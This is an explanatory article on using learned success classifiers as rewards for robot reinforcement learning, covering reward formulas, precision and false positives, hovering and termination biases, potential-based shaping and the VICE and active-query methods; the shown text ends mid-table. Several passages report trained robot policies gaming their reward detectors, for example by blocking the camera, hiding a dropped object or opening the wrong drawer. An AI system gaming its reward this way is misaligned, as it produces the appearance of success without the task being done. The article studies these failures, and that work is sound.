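# Learned success detectors as rewards for robot reinforcement learning: when sub-task completion classifiers work and when they mislead

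## What a success detector is and why robots are trained with one

A success detector, which some papers call a reward classifier, is a learned classifier that uses a robot's camera images and other sensor readings to predict whether the robot has completed a task or one step of it. Roboticists use its output as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error. The robot attempts the task, the detector scores the result, and a training algorithm makes behaviour that scored well more likely next time. Engineers then don't have to program a test of success for each new task, but the robot learns to do whatever the detector classifies as success, which may differ from what the engineers wanted.

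### Reinforcement learning through one example

Suppose a robot arm has to put a block away in an open drawer. It must grasp the block, place it in the drawer and push the drawer shut. Each of these is a sub-task, a step with its own completion condition. How to divide a task is partly a matter of taste. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark about robot failures, divides a very similar task with a bowl into five stages because it counts opening the drawer and letting go of the bowl separately.

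The state of the world at any moment includes the position of the block, the angles of the arm's joints and how far the drawer is open. The robot cannot access most of this directly, and instead receives observations, here camera images and readings from its own joints. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that takes in an observation and outputs an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. Classical planning methods calculate good actions, but they need a model of how each action changes the state. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2021) introduces reinforcement learning as a method for cases where nobody has that model and the robot must learn from samples of its own behaviour.

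One attempt at the task, from the starting arrangement until the robot finishes or runs out of time, is an episode. At each time step t of the episode the robot receives a number r_t, the reward. The return adds these up and gives later rewards less weight:

return = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + γ³·r_3 + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

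The simplest reward for the drawer task is 1 on the step at which the drawer closes with the block inside, and 0 on every other step. If the episode stops there, the return is γ raised to the number of steps taken. With γ = 0.99, a robot that finishes at step 50 gets a return of about 0.61, one that finishes at step 150 gets about 0.22, and one that never finishes gets 0. Discounting therefore favours faster success. With γ = 1, speed no longer matters, and the expected return is the probability of completing the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real arms to insert memory cards and assemble a shelf, and they describe their objective in much the same way in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The scheme remains common. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), for example, an automatic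 detector gives a reward of 1 on the step it classifies as a success and ends the episode.

A sparse reward is given only on completion. A dense reward also varies along the way, such as by rising as the gripper nears the block. A sparse reward is easy to specify, but an untrained policy learns nothing from it until it happens to succeed. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated arm that had to pick up one toy brick and stack it on another. When both bricks started on the table, the arm made no progress if rewarded only for the finished stack. It learned the full task once it was also rewarded for reaching and grasping the brick and for reducing the distances involved. Much of the interest in detecting sub-tasks comes from this problem. A robot rewarded for the grasp can learn to keep grasping long before it first closes the drawer.

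### Why the reward is hard to obtain on a real robot

In a simulator the reward is easy to compute, because the program that draws the block also stores its coordinates. *LIBERO* (2023), a collection of simulated household tasks, defines each task's goal in a file as conditions on objects and places. For a task like the running example, the software checks whether the object is in the drawer and the drawer is closed. Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, used ten of these tasks to test general-purpose AI models as robot controllers. The simulator checked the goal after every control step, while the models received only camera images and the arm's own readings. In one episode a model marked its task as done when a ketchup bottle was in the basket and the can of soup it should have put there was still on the table.

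A real robot is in the same position as those models, and it has no simulator to correct the verdict. Ibarz and colleagues describe scoring an attempt as a perception problem in its own right, and they list ways that engineers, themselves included, have avoided it. For a door-opening task, engineers fitted a motion sensor to measure the angles of the door and its handle. For a walking robot, they used motion capture to measure its speed. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) calls many such solutions "manual and tedious" and argues that a robot meant to learn outside the laboratory has to obtain its reward from its own sensors. People train policies directly on images to avoid building a vision system by hand, but *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that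 a programmed reward then requires either that same vision system or additional sensors.

A distance reward is easy to define as minus the distance between the gripper and the block, but it is harder to compute on a real arm. To do so, *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) needed a depth camera and a program that picked out the target object by its colour. That should work well enough for a bright block on a plain table, but it would fail for a brown block in a brown drawer, and the camera can't see the block at all once the drawer closes.

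Good dense rewards are hard to write even when every coordinate is known. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) examines the hand-written reward for opening a cabinet door in ManiSkill, a simulated benchmark. The reward ran to more than 100 lines of code with over 20 adjustable parameters, and its designers had spent more than a month on it. Yes-or-no tests for the stages of the same task took seven lines. Long formulas are also easy to get wrong. In the brick-stacking work, one version of the reward measured the grasp from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to earn reward by flipping the brick over. Under another version, the arm avoided stacking because stacking would have ended the reward for grasping. For some goals, the approach does not work at all. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) reports that a reward based on arm position failed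 for draping a cloth over a box.

The seven lines in ManiSkill were possible because the simulator provided contact forces and the angle of the door. On hardware, someone still has to supply the judgement of whether an attempt succeeded. *SLOPE* (2026) names the two common ways to do this, a visual classifier and a human operator who marks each attempt, and uses an operator. That is reasonable for a short experiment, but marking thousands of episodes takes a lot of labour. A classifier relies on people's ability to recognise a finished step at a glance, even when they would struggle to write down a test for it. They label example images, and a network learns the test from the labels. Luo and colleagues typically gathered about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure per task in about five minutes, and their classifiers generally exceeded 95% accuracy on evaluation data.

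Some sub-tasks don't need a learned success detector. If a gripper is told to close and its fingers stop before they meet, it is holding something. The 2025 work on active perception used this signal to reward its robot for grasping, though the signal doesn't show whether the object is the block.

### What a detector computes and how it errs

*Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations* (Mohtasib, Ghalamzan and colleagues, 2021) defines a success classifier as a function g = f(s), where s is an image or short sequence of images from the robot's camera and g is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the robot has achieved the task. Each training image is labeled 1 for success or 0 for non-success (the negatives), and training brings the classifier's outputs close to these labels. *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy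 Learning* (Mouliets, Ferrané and Cuayáhuitl, 2021) uses such a classifier in a very simple training loop for a simulated robot that grabs and lifts a cube. The robot captures an image, the classifier scores it, the score becomes the reward, and the policy picks the next movement.

Many systems apply a threshold to the score to get a yes or no. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks and gives a reward of 1 when the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. *WoVR+* (2026) trains classifiers for sub-tasks instead, one for each stage of packing a phone.

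The choice of input matters as much as the threshold. In the running example, a closed drawer can look the same with or without the block inside, so a detector that receives only the final image cannot establish whether the block is there, however well it is trained. It needs earlier images, or a record that the placing step succeeded before the drawer closed.

A yes-or-no detector can make two kinds of error: a false positive, where it reports that a step is complete when it isn't, and a false negative, where it misses a completed step. The invented counts below cover 1,000 attempts at the drawer task, of which 100 actually succeeded.

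| | Task complete | Task not complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports completion | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Detector reports no completion | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detector is right on 90 + 855 = 945 of the 1,000 attempts, an accuracy of 94.5%. Recall is the share of true completions that it catches, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of failures that it accepts, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of its positive reports that are correct, which is only 90 out of 135, or 67%, so a third of the rewards go to failed attempts.

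Precision also depends on how often the robot succeeds. If a less practised policy completes only 20 of 1,000 attempts, and the recall and false positive rate stay the same, the detector accepts 18 successes and 49 failures. Its accuracy rises slightly, to 94.9%, but its precision drops to 27%. Early in training, when successes are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most rewards go to failed attempts. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a detector with frequent false positives produced a substantially weaker policy on a real robot.

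Accuracy can also hide missed completions. Mohtasib and colleagues tested a standard image network on five kitchen tasks. It averaged 82% accuracy and 91% precision but only 52% recall, meaning that it rarely accepted a failure but missed almost half of the completions.

All these figures are computed at one threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measures how well the scores separate successes from failures without fixing a threshold. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) interprets AUROC as the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. For example, if three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2, the success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random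 scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC compares one success with one failure at a time, so it does not depend on how rare successes are. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, gives an example in which AUROC is 0.95 while average precision, a summary of precision over all thresholds, is 0.32. For robots, *TOPReward* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.965 for its best detector on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. That is a strong result on a nearly even mix, but a policy near the start of training fails far more often than it succeeds.

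### Judging behaviour and training on the judgment

A success detector can be used to judge existing behaviour, for example to sort recorded episodes or estimate how often a finished policy succeeds, or to supply the reward that trains a policy. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a detector with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 95.2% on held-out episodes from one type of robot arm, and leaves its use as a training reward to future work. This result is evidence of how well the detector judges existing behaviour, but much weaker evidence of how well it would work as a reward, because training changes the policy in response to the detector's scores, while recorded episodes stay the same.

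The central difficulty with using a detector as a reward is that training selects for behaviour that the detector scores highly. Suppose the detector judges each episode once, at the end, and gives a reward of 1 for a yes. Without discounting, the expected return is p × recall + (1 − p) × f, where p is the policy's true success rate and f is the false positive rate on that policy's own failures. Training can increase this return by raising either p or f. A fixed test set measures f on failures collected beforehand. During training the failures change, and the ones that the detector mistakes for success are rewarded and recur, so a false positive rate that is 5% on the test set can be far higher on the policy in training. The relevant measure is the on-policy error rate, which is the detector's error rate on the current policy's behaviour. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao,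 Gautam and colleagues (2026), likewise says that accuracy on existing records does not ensure reliability once optimisation drives the policy into new states. Singh describes a robot that had to push an object onto a marker but instead learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that was absent from the classifier's negatives. The classifier gave this a success probability of 1.0 with the object still off the marker. This is usually called exploitation or reward hacking.

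A detector's test score is therefore not enough to show whether it can serve as a reward. It also matters whether the policy receives the raw score or only a yes or no, which negatives the training set includes, and how detectors are chained so that the robot moves from grasping to placing to closing without being rewarded for a step it skipped. False positives usually do more harm than missed completions, and policy training finds them and makes them more frequent. Training a new detector for each step may also be unnecessary, since a pretrained vision-language model can answer questions about an image, and a preference-based reward, fitted to judgments of which of two behaviours is better, needs no completion labels.

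## Turning a detector's score into a reward

A success detector outputs a probability p for each observation, but training requires a reward r. Engineers have to choose a formula that converts p into r, whether the robot receives r at every step or only once, and when the episode ends. Even with the same detector, these choices can determine whether the robot learns to put a block in a drawer or to hold it above the drawer until time runs out.

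### Threshold, probability or logarithm

A thresholded reward is 1 if p exceeds a chosen cut-off and 0 otherwise. A probability reward is the score itself, r = p. A log-probability reward is the natural logarithm of the score, r = log p. The table shows the reward each formula gives, using *PAKT*'s cut-off of 0.85 for the thresholded reward.

| Detector's output p | Thresholded at 0.85 | r = p | r = log p |
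|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Thresholding preserves only which side of the cut-off a score falls on. If a robot's early attempts all score between 0.01 and 0.5 and the cut-off is above 0.5, they all get zero reward, which is the usual weakness of a sparse reward. The advantage is that near misses get no reward either. The best cut-off depends on how much harm false positives and false negatives each do.

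Using the probability p as the reward preserves the differences between attempts, but those differences are tiny early in training. A move from p = 0.01 to p = 0.02 adds only 0.01 to the reward. With log p as the reward, the same move adds 0.69, as much as a move from 0.5 to 1, because log p rises by the same amount each time p doubles. An untrained robot spends most of its time at low values of p, where log p varies most. Singh and colleagues, who used log p to train real robot arms, note that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the robot approaches its goal. When they do, the policy can improve before the robot has ever completed the task.

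A drawback of the logarithm is that it has no lower limit. A score of one in a million gives a reward of −13.8, while raising the score from 0.5 to 0.95 adds only 0.64. The reward can therefore differ more between two clear failures than between a doubtful result and a finished one.

Some evidence suggests that graded rewards are easier to learn well. *RoboReward* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to predict rewards from videos of simulated manipulation. Policies trained on the model's graded estimates of progress did nearly as well as a policy trained on the simulator's true success signal, but a policy trained on the model's yes-or-no predictions did significantly worse. The simulator's signal was also yes or no, so sparsity alone cannot explain the gap. Prediction error is the more likely cause, because a wrong yes-or-no prediction is off by the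 whole reward, while a graded estimate is usually off by less.

### Sharp classifiers and mixup

Unlike a progress model, which learns from graded labels, a success classifier learns only from zeros and ones. Those labels don't specify how to score a half-finished task, so the classifier can fit them perfectly with a score that stays near 0 until the task is complete and then jumps to 1. Singh and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to have such hard boundaries, because a small change in the input can change the output drastically.

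Suppose a detector outputs 0.001 when the block is 30 cm, 15 cm or 5 cm from its place in the drawer, and 0.999 when the block is in place. The log reward is −6.9 at all three distances and roughly 0 when the block is in place, so it gives the policy no more guidance than a sparse reward would. The logarithm can only magnify small differences that already exist in the score. If the three scores had been 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 as the block got closer, all would still look like clear failures, but log p would rise by 2.3 from each to the next.

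To smooth the score, Singh and colleagues used a technique called mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two examples. For images s_i and s_j with labels y_i and y_j:

blended image = λ·s_i + (1 − λ)·s_j

blended label = λ·y_i + (1 − λ)·y_j

The weight λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution and lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1 every value of λ is equally likely, and larger values of α concentrate λ near 0.5. If λ is 0.7, s_i shows a success and s_j a failure, then each pixel is a weighted average of 70% success image and 30% failure image, and the label is 0.7. The classifier therefore learns to give intermediate outputs for inputs between its two classes.

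In simulation, with α = 1, mixup greatly helped an arm learn to open a door and pick up a ball, but slightly hurt performance at pushing a mug. The varying benefit is not surprising, because a blended image of a full drawer and an empty one doesn't look like a half-finished task. Mixup makes the score change gradually between images, but it doesn't guarantee that the score rises as the robot makes progress.

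### Hovering and giving up

Suppose the robot's reward at every step is the detector's score, r = p. A block held just above the open drawer looks a little like a block inside it, and the detector gives it a score of 0.4. The robot earns 50 × 0.4 = 20 if it hovers there for 50 steps, but only about 1 if it finishes the task, because finishing ends the episode, so training will favour hovering.

The detector still classifies hovering correctly, since 0.4 is below any sensible cut-off. The problem comes from adding up its scores at every step. Discounting doesn't help much. With γ = 0.99, the 50 steps of hovering are still worth 15.8. Finishing at once would be better only if γ were below 0.6, but then a reward ten steps away would count for less than 1% of its value, which would make any long task nearly impossible to learn.

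A threshold removes the problem in this example, because hovering then earns 0 and finishing earns 1. Letting the episode run to its full length after completion also works. The robot then earns about 1 for every remaining step with the block put away, against 0.4 for hovering, so it earns more the sooner it finishes. But a state that the detector wrongly accepts also earns a reward at every remaining step. Rewarding the robot once and ending the episode limits each false positive to a single reward.

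*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analysed the same fault in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for behaviour classified as the expert's. One common reward formula, r = −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's output, is never negative. The paper gives an example with a start state, a middle state and a goal, in which the expert goes straight through. Moving from start to middle earns about 0.3, moving from middle to goal earns about 0.48, and stepping back from middle to start earns about 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77. A policy that steps back once and repeats the first move before continuing to the goal returns 1.06, so it earns more by looping than by copying the expert.

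The effect was just as clear on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible. With this formula, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. The same bias can also make a reward look better than it is. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with an untrained one that always output 0.5. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's performance, because a constant positive reward is enough to teach it not to fall. Good performance by a policy therefore doesn't prove that its reward model has learned anything.

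Rewards that are never positive, such as log p, can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the episode also ends if the block falls off the table, because the robot can't retrieve it. The detector outputs 0.1 until the task is complete, so each step earns −2.3. A robot that needs 40 steps to finish collects −92, while one that sweeps the block off the table after 5 steps collects only −11.5. The reward for completion is at most 0, so it can't make up the difference. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that when a task can end in several ways, heavy penalties can push an agent towards the quickest ending, whether or not it has done the task.

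*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two faults survival bias and termination bias. Both arise because training algorithms usually count everything after the end of an episode as zero. Ending an episode therefore lowers a robot's total reward if the remaining rewards would have been positive, and raises it if they would have been negative. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a simple test for this. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version, and an algorithm biased towards carrying on does the reverse.

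Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the problem by having the classifier learn a reward for the end state too, so that ending an episode is beneficial only if the expert's episodes end in the same way. With a success detector, a simpler option is to let only success end an episode early. *Robometer* (2026), a general reward model for robots, includes a training recipe of this type. The robot receives −1 at every step, or 0 on success, plus the model's estimate of progress between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the model's success probability exceeds 0.6, or after 240 steps. Hovering at an estimated progress of 0.4 now gives a reward of −0.6 per step, and only a successful ending can earn a positive reward. For a task with two stages, the recipe uses −2 instead of −1 during the first, so that moving on to the second always increases the reward.

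This design corrects both biases, but it also increases the reward for fooling the completion test, because a false positive now stops the penalties and adds a bonus. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a drawer task, 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer passed Robometer's 0.6 threshold, but only 73% of the successes did.

### Completion as an event

The log-probability reward also has a theoretical interpretation. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, treat success as an event that may or may not happen at each step. They write e_t = 1 if it happens at step t, and define the reward as the log-probability of the event given the state and action:

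r(s_t, a_t) = log p(e_t = 1 | s_t, a_t)

The designer must then specify when the event should happen. Fu and colleagues call this choice a query and describe three.

The ALL query requires the event to occur at every step. If the events at each step are independent given the states and actions, the probability of this is the product of the individual probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of the log p rewards. Ordinary training on log p, with an added term that encourages varied actions, therefore corresponds to the ALL query. This query suits tasks such as balancing on a unicycle or not crashing a car. It is a poor fit for the drawer task because it penalises the robot for every step before the block is put away, including steps that no policy could avoid.

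The AT query is for an event that should happen at one chosen step, and only the log p at that step counts toward the reward. It suits tasks where the robot has to be in a particular position at the end of an episode.

The ANY query asks for the event at least once before the episode ends. The value of an action then follows this equation, called a backup because it works backwards from later steps to earlier ones:

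Q(s_t, a_t) = log( p_t + (1 − p_t) · E[exp V(s_{t+1})] )

Here p_t is the probability that the event happens at step t, Q is the log-probability that it happens at step t or later, V is the corresponding quantity for the next state, and E averages over the possible next states. The chance that the event happens now or later is the chance that it happens now, plus the chance that it doesn't happen now times the chance that it happens later. If the chance now is 0.2 and the chance later is 0.5, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and Q is log 0.6, or −0.51.

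The ANY query requires the event to happen at least once, which is close to what people usually mean by completing a task. The block has to go into the drawer, but the exact step doesn't matter, and putting it in a second time adds nothing. Fu and colleagues recall the textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for picking up dirt and learns to dump it out and pick it up again. Under the ANY query, if the event is "dirt picked up" and the first pickup is certain, repeating it gains nothing. When the detector's output is always exactly 0 or 1, the ANY query leads to the same policy as the familiar sparse reward, which gives 1 on reaching the goal and then ends the episode.

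The ANY query still rewards hovering because it treats each step as an independent chance for the event to happen, even though the scores all reflect the same uncertainty about the same scene. Ten steps of hovering at p = 0.4 give a total probability of 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 0.994, which is higher than the 0.95 that the detector might give to a single image of the finished task. The payoff from hovering has dropped from 20 to just under 1, but it remains competitive with finishing. The query gives sensible results only if the detector's output is very close to zero for unfinished states.

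Fu and colleagues compared the ANY and ALL queries in simulation, with five trials for each result. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot runs to a target, and in Lobber, an arm throws a block to one. For these two tasks, they set the event probabilities with a formula based on distance. For the other three tasks, a classifier learned the probabilities, using the policy's own behaviour as negative examples. Lower numbers are better for all five tasks.

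| Task | Distance to goal | ANY | ALL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Average | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| HalfCheetah | Minimum | 0.97 | 2.01 |
| Lobber | Average | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Lobber | Minimum | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Maze, learned probabilities | Final | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Ant, learned probabilities | Final | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Pusher, learned probabilities | Final | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the ANY query brings the robot much closer to its target at its closest point, while the average distance stays about the same. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The largest difference is in HalfCheetah, where the minimum distance under ALL (2.01) is greater than the average distance (1.33). That is impossible if both numbers describe the same steps, so the row contains either a misprint or two different measurements. Lobber does favour ANY, but its two minimum distances differ by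 only 0.11, less than the spread across trials (0.20 for ANY and 0.21 for ALL). With learned probabilities, the case that matters for success detectors, the two queries perform about equally. The argument for ANY therefore rests more on what the query means than on these results.

### Potential-based shaping

Engineers often want the guidance of a graded score without the risk that the robot will collect the score instead of finishing. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published a method for this, called potential-based shaping. The engineer picks a function Φ, the potential, that estimates how promising each state is. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the base reward plus this extra term:

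F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot is paid for increases in potential and charged for decreases. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what happens when these terms are added up over an episode of N steps. Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel:

shaped return = base return + γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

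The robot cannot control Φ(s_0), the potential of its starting state. If the potential is also zero wherever an episode ends, the extra terms add the same constant to every policy's return from that start, so the best policy under the base reward remains the best.

In the drawer task, let the base reward be 1 for completion, let Φ be the detector's score p, and take γ = 1 for simplicity. If the score starts at 0, moving the block to a point above the drawer adds 0.4 to the robot's total reward. Hovering there adds nothing more, and with γ = 0.99 it would subtract 0.004 per step. Finishing adds the base reward of 1 and subtracts the 0.4, for a total of 1. If time runs out while the robot is hovering, the robot also loses the 0.4 and ends with 0. The graded score still guides the robot towards the drawer but no longer gives it an incentive to hover there.

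The potential has to be zero at every final state, including those caused by a time limit. Grześ gives an example in which one ending has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Their shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above about 0.1, the robot will prefer the ending with no base reward.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states the converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, an extra term that depends only on the transition between states must have this form to preserve the best policies in every environment. The paper also corrects a common description of the guarantee. Individual moves around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total return by looping.

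Because the guarantee holds for any potential, the potential can come from an unreliable source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets it from a vision-language model and keeps improving it during training. A bad potential can still lead the robot to explore in the wrong places and slow its learning, perhaps so much that it never finds the best policy, but it can't change which policy is best.

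The potential can also be the probability that the robot will eventually succeed. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a model to estimate this probability at each step. It differs from a success detector's output. An ideal detector would give a block above the drawer a score of 0, because the block is not in the drawer yet, but the block may have a 40% chance of ending up there. If the estimate is correct for the current policy, its average change from one step to the next is zero. A rise therefore indicates that the step went better than expected, which helps in deciding which actions to reinforce.

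Roboticists have begun to use these ideas on real arms. Su, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *IG-RFT*, combined a reward given only for successful episodes with a shaping term that rises around the completion of each sub-task. Their full system averaged 85% success on four long tasks, compared with 40% for standard reinforcement learning from recorded data. Human operators also corrected the robot during training, so shaping accounts for only part of the gain. The shaping term's potential depends on the fraction of the episode that has passed and doesn't return to zero at the end, so the guarantee applies only if all episodes finish at the same potential. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, instead rewarded the policy for visiting the kinds of states that successful attempts pass through. They proved that this leaves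 the best policy unchanged, and it sped up fine-tuning considerably in simulation and on real robots.

None of these methods can correct a wrong base reward. Suppose the base reward comes from a detector that accepts any closed drawer, even an empty one. With γ = 0.99, a robot that pushes the drawer shut at step 20 gets a return of 0.82, and a robot that puts the block away first and finishes at step 50 gets 0.61. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same Φ(s_0) from both returns, so closing the empty drawer still has the higher return.

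## Collecting the examples that train the detector

A detector's training images largely determine whether it accepts a closed but empty drawer. If every closed drawer in the training set had a block inside, the labels don't distinguish "block put away" from "drawer closed". Success images are fairly easy to collect, because a person can put the block away by hand and photograph the result. Failure images are harder to collect, because there are far more ways to fail than to succeed and nobody knows beforehand which failures the policy will produce.

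### A fixed set of success and failure images

In the simplest approach, engineers train the classifier once, on a fixed set of labelled images, and freeze it before reinforcement learning begins. This works as long as the policy keeps producing images like those in the set, but the classifier's output on unfamiliar images can be almost anything. Singh and colleagues argue that a fixed dataset prevents the policy from exploiting the classifier only if the negative examples cover the entire state space, which nobody can achieve with camera images.

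Suppose the negatives for the drawer task come from a robot that moves at random. Nearly all of them show the arm moving while the block sits on the table. A classifier can separate these from the successes by checking only whether the block is still on the table. It will score close to 100% on similar images, but it will also count a block knocked onto the floor as a success.

Fu and colleagues tested this method in simulation. They trained a classifier on success states and an equal number of states from a random policy, then used it to reward a four-legged robot for crawling to a goal 3 metres away. The robot finished an average of 2.71 metres from the goal with one event query, barely closer than it started, and 3.93 metres away with the other, farther than it started.

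More varied negatives don't guarantee safety either. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trained a reward model for a simulated arm on episodes from every stage of another policy's training, from random movement to expert skill. The model predicted a graded reward instead of a yes or no, but it failed in the same way. In a lifting task, the new policy dropped the object and still collected a high reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. In a stacking task, it blocked the camera's view of all the objects. The earlier policy had learned from the simulator's true reward, which gave no credit for either trick, so its episodes probably contained few examples of them.

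### The policy's own states as negatives

Fu and colleagues' method, known as VICE (variational inverse control with events), keeps training the classifier while the policy learns:

1. A person supplies examples of success.
2. The robot runs the current policy and records the states it visits and the actions it takes.
3. The classifier trains on the success examples with label 1 and the policy's recent data with label 0.
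4. The policy trains on the updated reward.
5. The loop returns to step 2.

When the policy exploits a classifier error, it produces the negatives that correct that error. Suppose the policy learns to hover with a block above the drawer because that scores 0.4. The next batch of negatives then contains many images of hovering, while the success examples contain none. The next round of classifier training lowers the score for hovering, and the policy has to try other behavior.

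The classifier in VICE, called a discriminator, has a special form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability density that the policy assigns to action a in state s, and p is a learned function. Training pushes D towards 1 on the success examples and towards 0 on the policy's data. The software can calculate π exactly, because it has the policy, so p is the only part left to learn. Dividing D by 1 − D gives p/π, and taking logarithms gives the reward:

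log D − log(1 − D) = log p − log π

The first term is the log-probability reward from the previous section. The second is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, which encourages variety. Without π in the formula, an action could get a low score just because the policy takes it often. For example, if D is 0.2 and π is 0.5, then p is 0.5 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.125. If π were 2 instead, p would be 0.5.

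The table compares VICE with the fixed classifier and with a true sparse reward from the simulator. It shows the average final distance to the goal over five trials under the ALL query (lower is better), with the spread between trials in brackets.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant (the four-legged robot) | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
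| Pusher (an arm pushing a cylinder) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

VICE clearly beat the fixed classifier on Ant and Pusher, but the difference in the maze was small compared with the spread. On Pusher, VICE also beat the true reward, presumably because its score rises as the cylinder nears the goal, while the true reward stays at zero until the cylinder arrives.

These results required 500 success states for Ant, 1,000 success images for the maze and 10,000 for Pusher. A network trained on only a few success examples can memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. The original method also needed fresh experience for every update, which adds up to millions of steps. Each success example had to include an action, which a photograph doesn't provide.

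Singh and colleagues adapted VICE to real robots by changing both of these requirements. They drew negatives from the replay buffer, a store of the robot's past experience, and sampled the missing actions from the current policy. This cut training to tens of thousands of steps. To reduce the number of success examples needed, they also had a person answer questions.

### Asking a person about the highest score

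The second method, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), starts with a classifier trained on a small labelled set. The policy trains for a fixed number of steps with log p as its reward. The software then shows a person the image of the highest-scoring state since the last query, and the person labels it as a success or a failure. The software adds the labelled image to the training set and retrains the classifier, and the policy continues training with the new reward.

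Asking about the state that the classifier scores highest can be more useful than asking about the one on which it is most uncertain, which is the more familiar rule in active learning. Suppose that since the last query the robot has visited one state that scores 0.5 and another that scores 0.98. The uncertainty rule would pick the first, which may be an odd view of an obvious failure that the policy will never visit again. The log rewards are −0.69 and −0.02, so training is steering the policy towards the second. If the second state is a failure, labelling it removes an error that the policy is about to exploit. If it is a success, the training set gains a confirmed positive, which is much rarer than a negative.

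Singh and colleagues say the uncertainty rule did not work very well in practice. They explain that the classifier only needs to be free of false positives that the policy can reach, not accurate everywhere, and only a high-scoring state can be a false positive. But querying the highest-scoring states is less useful for finding missed completions, because a real success with a low score won't be labelled while any other state scores higher.

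VICE-RAQ combines the two methods. It treats all visited states as negatives and adds a queried state to the positives if the person confirms it as a success. If the person says no, nothing changes, because the state is already among the negatives.

In 2019 Singh and colleagues compared the methods on a real seven-jointed arm. The policy received only an 84 × 84 pixel colour image, with no readings from the joints. For each task a person supplied 80 success images. The arm had to push a mug completely onto a coaster, drape a cloth smoothly over a box, or slide a book into any empty slot on a shelf. Training with queries took the following effort:

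| Task | Steps | Robot time | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 6,200 | About 90 minutes | 25 |
| Draping | 25,000 | About 4 hours | 50 |
| Bookshelf | 19,000 | About 3 hours | 75 |

People therefore labelled at most 0.4% of the states. The success rates, each over 10 trials, were:

| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
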